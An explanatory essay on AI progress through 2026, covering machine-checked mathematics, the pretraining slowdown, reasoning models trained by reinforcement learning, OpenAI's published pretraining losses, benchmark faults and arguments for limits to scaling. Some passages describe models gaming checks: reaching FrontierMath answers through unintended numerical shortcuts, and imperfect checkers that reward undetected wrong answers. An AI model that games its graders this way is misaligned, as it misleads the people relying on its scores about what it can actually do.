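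OpenAI has made much larger claims. In September 2026 it claimed that an unreleased model had produced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by the same model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

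Anyone with a computer can check a Lean proof, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Without a Lean proof, a specialist has to read the whole argument, which can take months for a long paper. The number 722 is therefore a count of manuscripts, not confirmed theorems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for solving the most famous open question about the Navier–Stokes equations, but its rules require publication and then at least two years in which mathematicians can find mistakes. A proof that first appeared in September 2026 could not win it before late 2028.

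### How checkable answers speed up progress

Neural networks improved quickly at mathematics largely because computers can check many of the answers, so developers can reward a model for correct answers during training without paying people to mark them. The model that set the 2023 record on MATH is an early example. OpenAI's researchers had a model write solutions to practice problems, kept those that ended in the right answer and trained the model on them. They did this only to teach it a tidy format, but Steinhardt guesses that it accounted for about 8 of the roughly 18 points by which the record rose, more than he attributes to the model's larger size.

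A checker also helps after training, because it can filter what the model produces. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 5% of attempts. In 100 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95^100 = 0.994

A model that is usually wrong can therefore solve the problem almost every time if someone pays for 100 attempts and a perfect checker picks out a correct one. Without a checker, the user has 100 answers, about five of them right, and cannot tell which. Minerva's method of taking the most common answer works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

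The checker has to be very reliable, especially on hard problems. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and also 2% of wrong ones. Of the 100 attempts above, it would accept about five right answers and two wrong ones. But if the model succeeded only once in 1,000 attempts, the checker would accept one right answer and about 20 wrong ones. Training on those would mostly reward the model for mistakes the checker missed. Lean accepts almost no invalid proofs, so it remains useful even when a model nearly always fails.

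A program that only compares final answers is weaker because it needs the answer in advance, so it can't help with an open problem, and it can reward poor reasoning. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that models correctly solved two Tier 4 problems by the combinatorics specialist Jay Pantone, but he found that they had used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Another contributor thought that models failed on his problem because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it.

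### Why other work may not follow

Most professional work has no equivalent of Lean. Software comes closest, because programmers can write tests, but a program may pass them all and still be insecure or do something its users don't want. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a shadow on a scan was cancer. A driverless car company's cars must drive hundreds of millions of miles to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. An employer who turns down an applicant never learns how well that person would have done the job. In such work, developers get fewer and less reliable corrections, and users can't safely generate 100 answers and keep the best.

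It is also unusually easy to try again in mathematics. A failed proof uses some computing time but harms nobody, and another attempt requires no laboratory, patient or permit. Rapid progress in mathematics is therefore good evidence that neural networks had not reached a general limit on reasoning, but weak evidence about how soon they can take over work in a hospital or a personnel department.

Two results complicate this explanation. Progress was slower than forecast on only one of Steinhardt's four tests, CIFAR-10 with altered pictures, even though a computer can instantly check whether a network has labeled a picture correctly. Easy checking is clearly not enough for fast progress when an opponent searches for the network's mistakes. The Olympiad result suggests that easy checking may not always be necessary either. The proofs ran to several pages of prose, and Alexander Wei of OpenAI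 said the company's model needed training methods that went beyond clear-cut, automatically checkable rewards. If those methods work as well on legal arguments or business plans, mathematics will be a better guide to other work than it now seems.

The choice of tests makes this hard to judge. Epoch AI's *AI in math* summarizes an argument by Epoch's Greg Burnham that designers of new reasoning tests must now give up at least one convenient feature, such as easy grading or short tasks. Earlier designers mostly didn't have to, so the scores that forecasters underestimated came largely from easily graded work. The forecasts about radiologists and driverless taxis, which were too optimistic, concerned whole jobs.

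## The pretraining slowdown of 2023 to 2025 and what followed

In November 2024, journalists reported that making language models larger had begun to bring disappointing gains, even though the models were improving quickly at mathematics. Figures OpenAI published two years later confirm that its pretraining improved little between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the end of 2025. Its models still became far more capable over that period, because developers had found another way to improve them. In 2026, OpenAI's pretraining began to improve quickly again.

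### The reports of late 2024

On 9 November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. According to the report, some OpenAI researchers thought Orion was not reliably better at programming. Four days later Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini model had fallen short of the company's hopes and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was behind schedule. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered on X that "there is no wall", while Marcus said that language models had reached diminishing returns.

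Fast Company's *How OpenAI's Jerry Tworek found a new way forward*, from December 2024, attributes the slowdown to new training data becoming scarce and additional computing power becoming very expensive. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators and a co-founder of OpenAI, focused on the data shortage in a talk that month at NeurIPS, the largest academic conference on machine learning. He said that pretraining as we know it would end.

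People soon dropped the words "as we know it". In Lee's *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*, a podcast conversation recorded a few days later, co-host Dean Ball summarized the talk as announcing the end of the pretraining era. Lambert, who led post-training at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, corrected him. Sutskever's claim applied only to pretraining by collecting more of the internet and training a larger network on it. It allowed for other kinds of data and for progress in the later stages of training.

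By the end of 2024, some people were claiming that larger pretraining runs were producing small gains. Many concluded from this that AI systems would soon stop becoming more capable.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had tried the model early, estimated that it had taken about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. He found everything a little better, but in ways that were hard to point to. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much for input text as it did for GPT-4o, its standard model, and ended their access to GPT-4.5 less than five months after its release.

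OpenAI's own tests showed that pretraining on more text had given GPT-4.5 a better memory for facts, but that o3-mini, a much cheaper small model trained to reason at length, easily beat it on problems that take many steps. GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of short factual questions correctly, compared with 38% for GPT-4o and 15% for o3-mini. On the AIME, a high school mathematics contest, GPT-4.5 scored 37% and o3-mini 87%.

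GPT-5 followed in August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called it "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models", but many users disagreed. On the first day, the software meant to send hard questions to a slower, more careful version broke down, so people often got the weaker version without knowing it. OpenAI had also removed older models that some users preferred, and had to bring back GPT-4o for paying customers. Landymore, in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, described a "disappointing launch" with only marginal gains on benchmarks, which revived talk that progress was hitting a wall.

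GPT-5's gains look marginal compared with OpenAI's o3, released four months earlier, but very large compared with the original GPT-4. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5 scored about 86% without tools, o3 scored 83%, and GPT-4 scored under 40%. The step to GPT-5 looked small because OpenAI had already released most of the improvement since GPT-4 under other names.

GPT-5 was also poor evidence about larger pretraining runs, because Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 was a better test of the claim about pretraining, and its modest results supported it.

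Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told the Guardian in late 2025 that there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall". Landymore put that sentence under the headline, but the article also quotes Bengio's view that progress would probably continue.

### How reasoning models improved by another route

OpenAI had released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, two months before the reports about Orion. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of steps before answering. On the AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. The gain came from reinforcement learning and using more compute to answer each question.

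OpenAI has not published its training method in detail, but DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a similar one. As in other reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the model writes several solutions and a program rewards each one, here with 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose two of eight solutions are right, so the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting this average gives each right solution an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25. (DeepSeek also rescales these numbers.) Training then changes the parameters in the direction given by

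the sum, over all eight solutions, of advantage × gradient of ln p(solution)

where p(solution) is the probability that the model gave to the whole text of that solution. The update makes the two right solutions more probable and the six wrong ones less probable.

The program does not indicate which steps were good. A right solution may contain a useless detour, which the update also reinforces. But over many thousands of problems, habits that occur more often in right solutions than in wrong ones become more common. Jerry Tworek, who led the work on o1, told Fast Company that the model tries one strategy and backtracks if it leads nowhere. He said earlier models probably did a little of this, and OpenAI tried to get much more of it.

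This method depends on pretraining. If all eight solutions are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has about an 8% chance of at least one success in eight tries. If better pretraining raises its success rate to 10%, that chance rises to 57%, and many more problems become useful for training. For example, OpenAI says GPT-4 used written reasoning steps well enough that the company decided to train for this ability, which led to o1.

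An experiment DeepSeek published in January 2025 shows how much reinforcement learning can improve a model without more pretraining. DeepSeek trained a finished base model using only automatic rewards for correct answers and for following the required format. The model's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its solutions grew longer as training went on.

Longer solutions help because they let a network do more calculation. A network does about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^12 operations to answer in 10 tokens. If it first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a thousand times as many. The model can also read what it has written, which lets it store intermediate results and find its own mistakes. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will solve a 20-step problem 36% of the time.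 If it learns to fix four out of five mistakes, its accuracy per step rises to 99%, and it solves the problem 82% of the time.

Reinforcement learning also has diminishing returns. Microsoft AI (2026) reports "log-linear" gains on mathematics and programming tests for its model MAI-Thinking-1 over many thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. With log-linear gains, if going from 100 to 1,000 steps adds ten points, the next ten points take 9,000 more steps. But in late 2024 developers had spent far less on reinforcement learning than on pretraining, so they could increase that spending many times over before it became a large part of the total cost.

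### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because single benchmarks saturate, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many tests into one score. It uses a method that examiners use to compare students who took different papers. Each model has an ability θ, and each test has a difficulty b and a number a that sets how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The expected share of correct answers is

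1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty of a test gets half of it right. A model two units above that difficulty gets 88%, and a model two units below it gets 12%. A computer finds the values of θ, a and b that best fit all the published results together. A new model can then take only the hard, recent tests and still get a score on the same scale as GPT-4, as long as enough models in between have taken both old and new tests. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

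| Release | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 |

The first three scores come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the fourth from its table of models and the last from its *AI software progress*. The index rose by 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, when the pretraining slowdown was said to have stalled progress.

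Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to part of the record and checking how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures, including the ECI, the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

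The fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Developers had not trained models for these conditions, which may explain the result, but Epoch AI also had too little data from before the reasoning models to detect a change reliably. The three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The index is therefore strong evidence that models kept improving at tasks of that kind, but weaker evidence of progress in areas such as writing or medical judgment.

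The acceleration also came at different times for different companies. In November 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the doubling of the index's pace in 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling only in late 2025. If AI progress were repeatedly accelerating, the leading models should by then have been improving at four times the original rate, but they were not. The blogger suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later and that this caused the same one-time jump. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives more weight to AI's help with research, which could explain about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration.

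### OpenAI's pretraining losses

Until late 2026, people outside the companies could only guess how pretraining itself was going. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of 13 of its models from GPT-3.5 onward. He measured the base models, which are the networks after pretraining, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of the training data. Weights & Biases reports that OpenAI had already relied on such code to judge GPT-4.5, because models may have seen public benchmark questions during training.

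OpenAI calls its measure log-perplexity, and we need the base of the logarithm to convert it to perplexity. In base 2, for example, a value of 0.99 would mean a perplexity of about 2. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the chart uses natural logarithms, so the perplexity is e raised to the published value.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
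| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| Model behind recent results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |

Small differences in log-perplexity add up over a long text. If log-perplexity falls from 0.91 to 0.76 per token, the total over 100 tokens of code falls by 15, so the code the programmer wrote is typically e^15 (more than three million) times as probable under the newer model.

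Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 in early 2026, and the latest models have a loss below 0.8. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki connects this with the company's recent results in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year, and after it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began getting solutions to long-standing questions one after another.

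GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, and o3's is 0.902, so the three probably share a base model or have very similar ones. The flat stretch therefore does not mean that OpenAI repeatedly tried and failed to improve its pretraining. For much of this period it was improving the models it already had, while chips were scarce and reinforcement learning offered cheaper gains.

GPT-4.5 was a serious attempt to scale up pretraining, with about ten times GPT-4's compute by Karpathy's estimate, and its loss supports the reports of disappointment. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, that much extra compute should remove about 30% of the reducible loss. Later models reached a loss of 0.76, so at least 0.15 of GPT-4's loss was reducible, and GPT-4.5 should have lowered it by at least 0.045. It lowered it by only 0.034. If the lowest possible loss is well below 0.76, the shortfall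 was larger. This check is rough because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to other text and Karpathy's figure is approximate.

Nobody knows how low the loss on this code could go. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of GPT-4's reducible loss if the floor were 0.6, but only a quarter if it were 0.3. According to Mint's *Explained*, OpenAI acknowledges this problem and expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the floor.

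### Did pretraining speed up sevenfold?

Two days after OpenAI's post, METR published its analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The paper fits two connected straight lines to the losses by release date, leaving out a model that OpenAI uses only internally. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast.

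Pachocki expects surprising new abilities when losses reach 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76 in November 2026, losses would fall to 0.70 in about April 2027 at the faster of the two rates and in mid-2029 at the slower one.

The factor of seven depends on how we treat GPT-4.5. Its loss in February 2025 was already about as low as that of GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026, so some of the rapid fall in 2026 only brought OpenAI's main models back to the level GPT-4.5 had reached. The lowest loss of any model to date fell by 0.034 in the two years from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, then by a further 0.116, to 0.76, in at most 21 months. Measured this way, instead of by fitting a line to all the models, the loss still fell roughly four times as fast in the second period.

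OpenAI attributes the steep fall mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation, according to a footnote reported by Free Press Journal. It adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. This explanation is plausible, because new data centers and research programs take years to produce results and may then produce them all at once. But OpenAI has not published how much compute went into each model. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. If the losses then lay on one smooth curve, the fall would be explained by OpenAI having used more compute. If the 2026 models lay below the earlier models' curve, its methods or data would have improved as well.

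Better data may account for a good part of the progress in pretraining. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of methods and public datasets from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The largest runs in the study used 10^19 operations, far fewer than it takes to train a commercial model, so the proportions may differ at OpenAI.

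Patel and Han compared their models on ten benchmarks because they did not think that loss on a fixed text could fairly compare models trained on different data. The same objection applies to OpenAI's chart. A company that puts more program code into its training data will lower its loss on program code, even if its models get no better at anything else. OpenAI had a strong reason to add code in these years, as programmers became some of its most valuable customers. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of 546 kinds of English text and code because low perplexity on one kind may not carry over to the others. If OpenAI also published losses on novels, medical articles and court judgments, for example, readers could see how general the improvement was.

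OpenAI's researchers have also used loss on company code to guide their work for years. If they kept the training recipes that did best on it, they may gradually have fitted their methods to that code, even though no model trained on it. A result from Microsoft makes it less likely that this explains the whole fall. Microsoft measured its own MAI-2 Base model on the same code and got 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Head Topics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*. But Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, warned that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports.

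Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) it introduced with GPT-4o.

A new tokenizer can change the loss even if the model predicts no better or worse. Suppose the errors on a file add up to 900 and the old tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, so the loss is 0.90 per token. If the new one splits it into 950 longer tokens and the model predicts the file equally well, the loss rises to 0.95. For the loss to stay at 0.90, the total error would have to fall to 855, a 5% improvement. GPT-4o's tokenizer has about twice as many different tokens as GPT-4's and tends to split text into fewer pieces, so the models may have improved during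 some of the flat stretch after GPT-4. The switch cannot explain the fall in 2026, though, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again, to one with shorter tokens. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens would make the losses comparable.

OpenAI also admits that its sample of code is small. Suppose it contains 100,000 tokens and the error on a single token has a standard deviation of 2. The average would then have a standard error of 2/√100,000, or about 0.006. Errors within one file tend to be correlated, which makes the true uncertainty larger. Testing every model on the same code makes comparisons between them more precise. A sample of this size would be too small to reliably distinguish 0.904 from 0.902, but a fall of more than 0.1 is far too large to be noise.

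OpenAI's pretraining therefore almost certainly improved faster in 2026, but 13 models and one company's code are too little evidence for a figure as precise as a factor of seven. That figure is also weak evidence of how fast ability improved. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the ECI rose by 16 points in 13 months, close to its pace since late 2024. Anthropic has since published its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and it also falls over time.

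### What the claims of 2024 got right and wrong

Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the same models' scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI, IT之家 reports. He wanted to show that a limit on pretraining loss would not reliably limit what models can do, but the comparison also tests the claims of 2024. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's version probably includes more programming and more tasks that a model does on its own, so its scores differ somewhat from Epoch AI's.

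| Model | Release | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

The people who said in 2024 that pretraining was yielding small gains were right. GPT-4.5 was one of the most expensive models anyone had trained, yet o1 beat it by 5.5 points with a base model no better than GPT-4o's. GPT-4.5 still scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, so even the disappointing pretraining run produced a real improvement.

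Models kept becoming more capable despite the slowdown in pretraining. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though the two came out less than a year apart and had almost the same loss. A forecaster could have predicted this without OpenAI's secret figures. When The Information published its report in November 2024, anyone with a ChatGPT subscription could already use o1-preview, and OpenAI had published charts showing that the model's AIME score rose with more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

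Sutskever's narrower claim is harder to judge. Pretraining has not ended, and in 2026 it improved faster than at any time since GPT-4. But he had spoken only of pretraining "as we know it", and without details of OpenAI's training data and methods, outsiders cannot tell whether the 2026 models return to the old recipe or use a new one.

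## Two Stanford reports of 2026 and the arguments for a ceiling

Twelve days before OpenAI published its losses, an expert panel convened by Stanford University wrote that scaling, meaning training on ever more compute and data, was running into limits. Another Stanford report, the AI Index, had concluded in April that "AI capability is not plateauing". Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, quoted that sentence against critics who think the easy gains are over. The two Stanford statements can both be true, because the panel was describing what goes into training and the AI Index was describing test results.

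### What each report measured

The AI Index is an annual collection of statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its editors express the year's best score on each test as a percentage of a human score. *Technical Performance* (Stanford HAI, 2026), the chapter on capability, shows that many of these percentages were still rising quickly in 2025. On OSWorld, in which AI agents carry out ordinary tasks on a computer, accuracy rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within six points of human performance. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that scores on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, rose from 20% to 77.3%. The chapter also lists weaknesses, including that the best model read analog clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, and that robots succeeded at only 12% of household tasks.

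AI100, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, assesses the field every five years. Its 2026 panel attributed the main advances since 2021 to more compute and data. But developing a leading model cost about $5 million in 2021, while training one cost nearly $500 million in 2026, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), and the panel found that good new training text is scarce. The panel expects the next phase to rely on better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, but it gives no date for this change.

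The panel also wrote that, if the current pace continues, "we should expect the next five years to surprise us just as much" (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). The panel had reason to be humble, because the 2021 panel did not foresee ChatGPT. *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), Stanford HAI's announcement of a talk by the panel's chair, raises the question of why insiders underestimated how far scaling would go.

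Capability had already kept rising despite one disappointing input, when o1 overtook GPT-4.5. The Index is therefore good evidence that capability had not plateaued by early 2026, but it doesn't show what the next gains will cost. The panel's warning about limits is plausible for the longer term, though OpenAI's losses suggest that at least one company was not yet held back by them in 2026.

### The faults in SWE-bench Verified

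The Index reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rose from about 60% of a human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. Banyan Hill presented these percentages as the share of software engineering problems AI solved. A timeline in the same chapter of the Index puts the share of the test's problems solved at 76.3% for GPT-5.1 and 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in late 2025.

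The benchmark consists of 500 problems from a dozen open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and writes a change to the code. A computer then runs tests the model hasn't seen, including some that the original programmer's fix had to pass.

OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, seven weeks before the Index came out. Reviewers examined 138 problems that models often failed and found serious faults in at least 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 cases, the tests required details of the original fix, such as a function name that wasn't in the problem description. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for.

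The reviewers had picked problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% fault rate applies only to those problems. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the 500 in the whole test. A programmer who solved every problem correctly, but was marked wrong on those 82 because of the faults, would score 83.6%. Scores of 77% were therefore closer to the practical maximum than they looked.

OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training and could reproduce parts of the original fixes from memory. Faulty tests lower a model's score and remembered answers raise it, and nobody knows how large either effect is for each model. The jump in 2025 is therefore poor evidence of how fast programming ability grew, and a levelling off near 80% would have been equally poor evidence of a plateau. The editors' broader conclusion still holds, because scores also rose on many other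 tests.

They also warn that up to 42% of the questions in widely used tests are invalid. That figure comes from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and may not be the share of all its questions that are faulty. The chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. If it means that here, reviewers found 21 faulty questions among the 50 most suspicious, in a test with more than 1,300 questions.

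### The supply of human text

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that developers would probably run out of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they moved the date later, partly because well-filtered web pages had proved as useful as books and papers, and partly because developers can train a model on the same text several times with little harm. They put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected a single training run to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028.

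Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the Index's chapter on what goes into AI, still gives the range of 2026 to 2032. According to the chapter, leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, although the largest companies no longer disclose the amount. If a large training run used 30 trillion tokens in mid-2025 and training sets grew 2.5-fold a year, a run would reach 300 trillion in early 2028. Some leading researchers say the good text has already run out. They may be counting only text they can obtain, since many websites have begun to forbid AI companies from collecting their pages.

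Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, ten times as much text would roughly halve the part of the loss that comes from having too little text. Once that text had been used, this part would stop falling, though larger networks could still reduce the rest of the loss. Training on the same text more times wouldn't help much, because Villalobos and his colleagues had already allowed for repetition in their 300 trillion tokens, and Lovelace and colleagues found that the damage from repetition grows with each pass.

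The main alternative is synthetic data, meaning text that AI systems generate. Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that it can fully replace human text in pretraining. Mixing the two sometimes made training five to ten times faster, but the resulting models were no better than those trained on human text alone. Models trained only on synthetic text have done well when they were small or had a narrow task.

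The strongest reply to the data argument is that checking a model's output can add new information, even though generating more text in the style of its training data adds little. If a model writes 100 proofs and the proof checker Lean accepts three, those three provide information that the model didn't reliably have before. The shortage of text therefore suggests that developers will move from collecting text to generating and checking it by about 2028, and that progress will be slower in fields where results are hard to check.

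### Cost, electricity and chips

The rising cost of each gain in a scaling law only slows progress when companies can no longer increase their spending fast enough.

The AI100 panel's figures imply that the cost of a leading model grew 100-fold in five years, or about 2.5 times a year. At that pace, a model would cost $50 billion in 2031, less than a tenth of the $582 billion that, according to Lynch, companies invested in AI worldwide in 2025. In 2036, a model would cost $5 trillion, about what Germany produces in a year. Unless AI makes the world economy far larger, growth in spending has to slow by the mid-2030s.

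The best reply is that existing abilities get cheaper even as new ones get more expensive. An earlier edition of the AI Index found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A company that could no longer afford larger training runs could still sell its existing models to many more customers.

Electricity may become a problem sooner than money. The world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, and AI data centers had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts (GW) in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. If computing capacity keeps growing at that rate and chips do 40% more work per unit of energy each year, roughly their past rate, power would have to grow by a factor of 3.3/1.4, or about 2.4, a year and would reach nearly 390 GW by 2028. The whole United States uses about 500 GW on average. Computing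 capacity almost certainly can't keep growing at its recent pace until the end of the decade. Local opposition also makes growth harder. Constantin reports that American voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

Some of the earlier growth also came from advantages that can't be repeated. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that when ChatGPT appeared, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI chips. The essay estimates that AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the beginning of 2022, which is hard to reconcile with Stanford HAI's rate, equivalent to a factor of about 120 over four years. Under either estimate, an industry that has already switched its factories has to build new ones to expand further.

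If growth in total compute slowed from 3.3 to 1.5 times a year, a tenfold increase would take almost six years instead of two. Compute for the largest training runs could grow faster than the total for a while if those runs used a bigger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a run with about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute would still be feasible by 2030. If the argument from power and chips is right, growth will therefore slow, probably starting between 2028 and the early 2030s. Compute could also suddenly stop growing at any time, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and a war or a large earthquake could close its factories.

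### LeCun on models of the world

Yann LeCun, whose networks read bank checks in the 1990s, thinks that language models are the wrong kind of system for human-level intelligence, however much compute they use. In his view, an intelligent system needs an internal model of the world to predict the effects of its actions. He doubts that a network can learn such a model from text, because people rarely write down what every child learns by watching and touching things. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that works on an alternative to language models.

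In 2024 LeCun compared the data a young child takes in through the eyes with the text used to train language models. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimated that the optic nerves carry around 20 megabytes a second. This comes to about 10^15 bytes, some 50 times as much as the training text of the largest models of the time. Much of this visual data is repetitive, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in useful information. LeCun replies that repetition is what lets a network learn by prediction.

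Experiments on whether networks form models of the world have had mixed results. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its next moves changed to fit the altered board. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on directions for taxi journeys in New York. It gave valid routes almost every time, but the map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%.

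The failure of robots at household tasks supports LeCun. But networks don't have to learn from text alone. Stanford HAI describes tests in which Veo 3, Google DeepMind's video-generating network, simulated floating objects and solved mazes without training on either task. LeCun's own alternative is also a neural network, one that learns from video by predicting an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of every pixel.

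LeCun therefore predicts that something better will replace the current kind of language model as the core of AI systems. In January 2025 he expected this to happen within three to five years, or between 2028 and 2030. In September 2026 he still held that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. His forecast will be hard to judge if companies combine language models with the proposed replacement, because both sides could then claim to have been right.

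### Sutskever on generalization

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, who by then ran Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a model to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student practices for 100 hours and does nearly as well in contests. The second student would probably have the better career, but developers train models like the first, by collecting every contest problem they can find and making more.

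This would explain why a model can score very well on a test and then fail at ordinary work. Sutskever's example was a model that fixes one bug by introducing another and, when told about the second, brings back the first. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show a similar gap. Tests favor tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which are more clear-cut than real work.

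The strongest reply is that enough practice on enough tasks may substitute for good generalization. The best evidence for it comes from mathematics. In *AI #196*, a newsletter from late November 2026, Mowshowitz reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic has since shortened the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If mathematicians confirm that the formal statement is the right one, Claude can't have copied the answer from its training data. But Sutskever's point is about how much practice a system needs, and practice is unusually easy to generate in mathematics. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, and we can't tell from a network's proofs whether it could do the same.

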